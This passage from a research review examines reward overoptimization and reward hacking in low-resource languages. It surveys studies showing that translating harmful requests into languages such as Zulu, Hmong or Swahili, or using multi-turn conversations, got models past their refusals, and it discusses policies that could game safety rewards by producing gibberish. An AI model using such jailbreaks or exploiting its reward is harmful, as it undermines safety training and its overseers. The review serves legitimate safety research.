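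This is evidence against a general collapse by 100 samples, where the KL divergence is 3.6. With the weak scorer in the first table, the gain there would have shrunk from 0.35 to 0.07. But the published curves are averages over all the languages. If eight languages gained 25 points and Punjabi lost 20, the average would still be a gain of 20. Gupta and Srikumar give results for separate languages only at 100 samples, so we can't tell whether any language peaked earlier.

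They did find a decline with a different scorer, a language model that picked the text to which it assigned the highest probability. With this scorer, drawing more samples sometimes made answers to programming and mathematics prompts worse. Those results are averages over seven languages, including English, so they do not link the decline to scarce data.

Khairi and colleagues stopped at five samples in most tests. When a strong reward model picked the answer, the margin of wins over losses was almost the same in English (10.8 points) as in the six other languages (11.0). In French, Japanese and Russian, they tested up to 20 samples and found that most of the gain came from the first three to five. All seven languages are high-resource, and five samples correspond to a KL divergence of 0.8, too low to reach the peak even for the invented weak scorer.

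### A 23-language run that got worse

Reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting policy than best-of-n. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained Aya 23 8B with RLOO, a method that, like GRPO, compares outputs for the same prompt. Most runs used 50,000 prompts and performed best at the end of training, after two passes through the data. But one run, with 230,000 prompts in 23 languages, deteriorated significantly after half a pass.

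Dang and colleagues suggest overoptimization as a possible cause, since the larger run covered more languages and prompts in which the reward model might be easy to exploit, but they did not test this. The amount of training is a simpler explanation. The large run began to deteriorate after about 115,000 prompts (half a pass through 230,000). The other runs ended before that, at 100,000 (two passes through 50,000), and one of them covered the same 23 languages without declining.

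The reward model's accuracy does not single out any language either. It agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.9% of English pairs and averaged 87.3% agreement across the 23 languages. Among the four other languages with separate figures, agreement ranged from 84.4% in Turkish to 91.0% in Portuguese. However, these pairs came from other models, so they may not have included the kind of output the policy wrote when it got worse.

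Dang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which is a form of early stopping, but not whether the best checkpoint differed between languages. If it did, a single stopping point would be too late for some languages and too early for others.

### An experiment that would trace the curve

None of these studies plots true quality against KL divergence separately for languages with different amounts of data. *Mending the Holes* varied the reward weights, which changed the reward rather than the amount of optimization, so its sweep does not provide these curves.

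The cleanest test would keep the language fixed and vary only the reward model's preference data. Researchers could choose a language that the policy writes well and that has enough native speakers to rate outputs, such as Swahili. They would train several reward models from the same base model on the same English preferences, plus 0, 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 comparisons by Swahili speakers. Each reward model would pick from the same pool of Swahili answers. Because the policy and tokenizer would be identical, any shift in the peak would come from the preference data.

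Best-of-n is the natural place to start, because the same pool of answers can be used for every value of $n$. Native speakers would rate only the answers each reward model chooses. With 200 prompts, ten values of $n$ between 1 and 1,000, and three raters per answer, this would take at most 6,000 ratings for each reward model. The raters should score correctness and fluency separately and mark any text in the wrong language, so that researchers could tell what caused a fall in quality.

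If scarce data only add random error, the curves for the weaker reward models should be flatter but still rising at 1,000 samples. If scarcity creates errors that a search can exploit, those curves should peak at smaller $n$. The researchers could then repeat the test with policies that start with different shares of English. An earlier peak for the policy with more English would show that the peak's position also depends on how often the policy produces exploitable outputs.

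A second stage would use reinforcement learning, with several random seeds and ratings at regular checkpoints. The researchers should leave out the KL penalty, since Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like early stopping and did not improve the quality reached at a given divergence. They could still measure divergence with the estimator Samuel and colleagues used for Norwegian, which requires almost no extra computation. To compare Swahili with English or Amharic, they would need to report divergence for passages with the same content as well as per token.

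## What jailbreak and safety studies show about weakly covered languages

Safety researchers have compared how the same model behaves in many languages after preference training, but they have mostly studied jailbreaks rather than reward hacking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developers trained it to refuse. Users find jailbreaks after training, without changing the model's weights, whereas in reward hacking, training moves the policy towards a weakness in the reward, without any hostile user.

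Jailbreaks and reward hacking in weakly covered languages can have the same cause. If preference data contain refusals of dangerous requests only in English, a policy may not learn to refuse them in Zulu, and a reward model trained on the same data may not learn to penalize dangerous Zulu answers. A jailbreak exposes the policy's weakness directly, but the reward model's weakness does harm only if a policy trained against that model learns to produce answers the model overrates.

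### Early tests on GPT-4

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and labelled each reply as harmful, a refusal or unclear. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but to 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Among the eight languages with more data, the highest rate was 13%, in Bengali.

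The study is best known for finding that GPT-4 answered 79% of requests harmfully in at least one of four low-resource languages. That figure reflects what an attacker could have achieved by trying all four. The average for a single language was 35%.

Yong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had learned to understand these languages better than it had learned to refuse in them. They could not test this explanation because OpenAI had not published the training data.

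*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's replies in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. Among relevant replies, 0–2% were harmful in the high-resource languages and 25–38% in the low-resource ones.

The other failure was that GPT-4 often gave irrelevant replies. Its replies were relevant at least 98% of the time in the high-resource languages, but only 65% of the time in Kamba, a Kenyan language, and 82% in Armenian. A translation model put the replies into English and GPT-4 itself then classified them, so some of the errors may come from the grading.

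### Preference training on translated data

Shen and colleagues then tested whether preference training in the weaker languages would fix these failures. With a small translation model, they translated English preference data on helpful and harmless answers into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on good answers in all ten languages, trained a reward model on the translated pairs, and used it to train the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning.

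The table also includes Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The table shows harmful answers as a percentage of relevant replies, and relevant replies as a percentage of all replies.

| | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| **Fine-tuning** | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
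| **Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning** | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| **Meta's chat version** | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Fine-tuning lowered the share of harmful responses by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by 10 in the low-resource ones. (The paper gives the first figure as 23, apparently because the researchers subtracted from the low-resource baseline.) Reinforcement learning then undid much of this improvement. In the low-resource languages, the final policy was only 2.4 points better than the untrained model.

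Part of the problem was the reward model, which scored the better answer higher in 63.3% of pairs in the high-resource languages but 49.4% in the low-resource ones, about the rate expected from guessing. English-trained reward models have transferred much better to other languages, but mostly to ones with plenty of data.

Shen and colleagues trace both failures to pretraining, where they conclude the model learned too little of the low-resource languages to benefit from later training stages. Before safety training, the model was almost equally harmful in both groups. The gap in harmful answers appeared only with safety training, even though the translated data covered every language equally. Fine-tuning on a single high-resource language made the model safer in the high-resource group, but fine-tuning on a single low-resource language did not help.

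Poor translation is another possible explanation. If the translated Kamba pairs were garbled, a reward model would have learned little from them however well it knew the language. To test the role of pretraining, Shen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful share was 2.4 points lower than with ordinary Llama 2 in both groups, so the extra pretraining helped slightly but did not narrow the gap between them.

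### How useless answers affect safety scores

An irrelevant reply is neither harmful nor a refusal, so a model's safety score depends on how researchers count it. Yong and colleagues reported the share of all replies that were harmful, which effectively counts irrelevant ones as safe. Shen and colleagues excluded irrelevant replies. Other researchers count everything except a proper refusal as a failure. The table applies all three methods to the GPT-4 results from 2023.

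| | Harmful, share of all replies | Harmful, unclear replies left out | Anything except a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Scots Gaelic** | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| **Zulu** | 53% | 76% | 83% |
| **Guarani** | 16% | 47% | 82% |
| **Hmong** | 29% | 86% | 95% |

GPT-4 looks safer in Hmong than in Zulu by the first method and less safe by the other two. It refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, and two thirds of its replies were unclear. Some of these unclear replies were repetitive or nonsensical, and others just translated the request into English. A later model with better Hmong but no better safety training could therefore give more harmful answers.

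The apparent benefit of Meta's safety training also depends on how harmful replies are counted. In the low-resource languages, the harmful share of relevant replies fell from 80.4% to 57.0% after training. But a larger share of replies were relevant, so harmful replies remained about a fifth of the total.

In training, this could lead to reward hacking. If a safety reward penalizes only harmful content, nonsense in Hmong gets the same reward as a careful refusal. A policy that often writes nonsense in Hmong might then write more of it, because that would be an easy way to avoid the penalty. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

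One remedy is to require answers to be relevant as well as safe, as government AI institutes did in a joint test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in ten languages, with up to 699 prompts in each. Human annotators made the final decision on whether an answer was acceptable. For both models, every language came within about 10–15% of the English result.

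Gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. In several languages, the models opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful information, and a careless grader could mistake these answers for refusals. The institutes ran the test once per language and had few annotators for most languages, so small differences between languages mean little.

### The gap between safe and unsafe answers

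Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured safety training from inside the model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a safe and an unsafe answer. For a request $x$, a safe answer $y_s$ and an unsafe answer $y_u$, they define the reward gap as

$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_s|}\log \pi(y_s \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_u|}\log \pi(y_u \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. A gap of zero means that the model finds the two answers equally probable per token, and a large positive gap means that it strongly favours the safe one. The "reward" in the name comes from methods such as DPO, which treat a policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward.

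The table shows the average gap for 100 safety-related requests per language, with the attack success rate in brackets. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful unless the model gave a meaningful refusal.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 1.58 (9%) | 2.32 (0%) | 1.87 (13%) |
| **Chinese** | 0.36 (22%) | 0.69 (9%) | 1.81 (9%) |
| **Arabic** | 0.60 (15%) | 0.76 (4%) | 0.78 (20%) |
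| **Korean** | 0.29 (50%) | 0.44 (14%) | 0.69 (21%) |
| **Bengali** | 0.04 (55%) | 0.42 (24%) | 0.14 (69%) |
| **Swahili** | 0.05 (57%) | 0.41 (26%) | 0.20 (98%) |

Within each model, attacks succeeded less often in languages with a larger gap. The rank correlation is between −0.89 and −1, though it is based on only six languages. Llama barely favoured the safe answer in Bengali and Swahili.

Tokenization may exaggerate the differences between languages. Suppose the safe and unsafe answers each have 100 tokens in English and 300 in Bengali, and the safe answer's total log-probability is 150 higher in both languages. The per-token gap would be 1.5 in English and 0.5 in Bengali, even though the model favours the safe answer equally strongly in both.

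The correlation also depends on how the gap is defined, and it does not hold for every implicit reward. When Zhao and colleagues used DPO's formula, which compares the model with its version before safety training and does not divide by length, Llama's largest gap was in Bengali. They prefer their own formula, partly because unsafe answers tend to be longer.

### Training towards the English gap

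Zhao and colleagues used the English gap as a target for other languages. Their method, MPO, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}_t - \mathrm{RG}_{\mathrm{en}}\big)^2 + \lVert h_{\mathrm{en}} - h_{\mathrm{en}}^{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{RG}_t$ is the gap in the target language and $\mathrm{RG}_{\mathrm{en}}$ the original model's gap for the same example in English. For Llama, the scaling factor $\beta$ was 1. If the model favours the safe Swahili answer less strongly than the English one, the first term widens the Swahili gap. If training overshoots, the same term narrows it again. The second term keeps the model's internal vectors for English requests ($h_{\mathrm{en}}$) close to the original ones, to protect its English.

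The training data were 100 English preference pairs and their machine translations into six languages. The table shows Llama's attack success rate on MultiJail, a separate set of harmful requests, before and after training on this data with DPO or MPO.

| | Before training | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| **Chinese** | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| **Arabic** | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
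| **Korean** | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| **Bengali** | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| **Swahili** | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

The DPO results matched the pattern Shen and colleagues found, with a large improvement in Chinese and almost none in Swahili. MPO improved safety in every language, and Llama's general abilities in the six other languages changed little or improved. ORPO, an existing method, also reduced the rate to 18.7% in Bengali and 21.3% in Swahili. Translated preferences can therefore make a model safer in a low-resource language without more pretraining, at least if the model already knows the language reasonably well.

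Qwen2.5 was poor at Swahili, scoring 2.4 out of 10 in a test of ordinary conversation, and its replies were often unrelated to the request. MPO lowered the success rate of Swahili attacks on the model only from 98.1% to 92.4%. Most of the attacks counted as successful may have produced useless answers rather than harmful ones. MPO's small effect fits the view that pretraining limits what safety training can do.

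Zhao and colleagues also replaced the English gap with a fixed target between 0.1 and 20. Higher targets made the model safer on MultiJail but much worse at general tasks, and eventually it broke down. This resembles overoptimization, but the results are averaged over languages, so they don't show whether performance fell sooner in low-resource languages.

### Low-resource jailbreaks in 2026

Translation alone had become much less effective as a jailbreak by 2026. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, using 47 standalone requests whose machine translations had scored unusually well for quality. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). The models, which also included GPT-4o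 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were already old by 2026.

Marx and Dunaiski found that language had a statistically significant effect on whether replies were harmful, harmless or unrelated to the request. The effect was no longer significant when they compared harmful replies with all others ($p = 0.089$), so the clearest difference between languages was in unrelated replies. Every model had its lowest harmful rate in English, so there may still have been a small difference in harm that 47 requests were too few to establish.

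Conversations with several turns produced harmful answers far more often, but the models were not generally more vulnerable in the low-resource languages. Depending on the model, harmful answers appeared in 52.7–83.6% of English conversations and 41.8–70.9% of Kiswahili ones. The rates were even lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the models also produced more gibberish.

Marx and Dunaiski blame poor translation for these lower rates. When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, the average rate rose from 45.7% to 58.0% in isiXhosa and from 49.1% to 61.7% in isiZulu. But it rose more in English, from 72.7% to 88.1%, where there was nothing to translate. People may have adapted to the model's replies better than a fixed script could, and the experiment does not separate this advantage from the effect of better translation.

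### What developers test

Developers report high safety scores for newer models, but mostly in widely spoken languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Across all seven languages combined, the model avoided helping with the harm in 94.67% of cases without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and in 99.53% with the one used in the Claude app. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages.

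The capability tests in Anthropic's card cover 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, with an average accuracy of 94.0%. *Multilingual support*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, lists scores for Yoruba from 87.0% to 98.5%. Claude models evidently understand enough Yoruba for a safety test to be informative. Good results in Hindi or Korean are only indirect evidence of how the models would do in Yoruba.

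Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model's score on an automated safety test "across multiple languages" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro. This change does not show how safe either model is, and an average could hide a decline in one language.

OpenAI's safety benchmarks for GPT-5 also covered multiple languages and scored whether each answer was "not unsafe". The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is similarly whether the model's response and actions break the company's safety policies. Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these tests. An irrelevant answer can pass on measures like these. That matters little in languages the model writes well, but it could make a model look safer than it is in languages it handles poorly.

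### Uneven training or an exploited reward

The jailbreak results are good evidence that safety training worked better in some languages than in others, particularly in older models. They don't provide evidence that a policy exploited its reward, because most of these researchers tested finished models and could not see whether harmful answers had become more common during training or had earned a higher reward, as the definition of reward hacking requires.

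Shen and colleagues come closest to studying reward hacking, because they used reinforcement learning to train a policy against a learned reward model in low-resource languages. After training, the share of harmful answers in those languages was 7.4 percentage points higher than with the fine-tuned policy they started from. This could be reward hacking if the reward model systematically overrated harmful answers. But the share rose by 8.6 points in high-resource languages, where the reward model was more accurate, so the reward model's weakness in languages such as Kamba and Igbo cannot be the whole explanation.

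Accuracy near 50% is also inconclusive, because it could come from random errors or from systematic ones that a policy can exploit. To tell these apart, researchers would need to record rewards separately for each language during training and check whether harmful answers received higher rewards than refusals.
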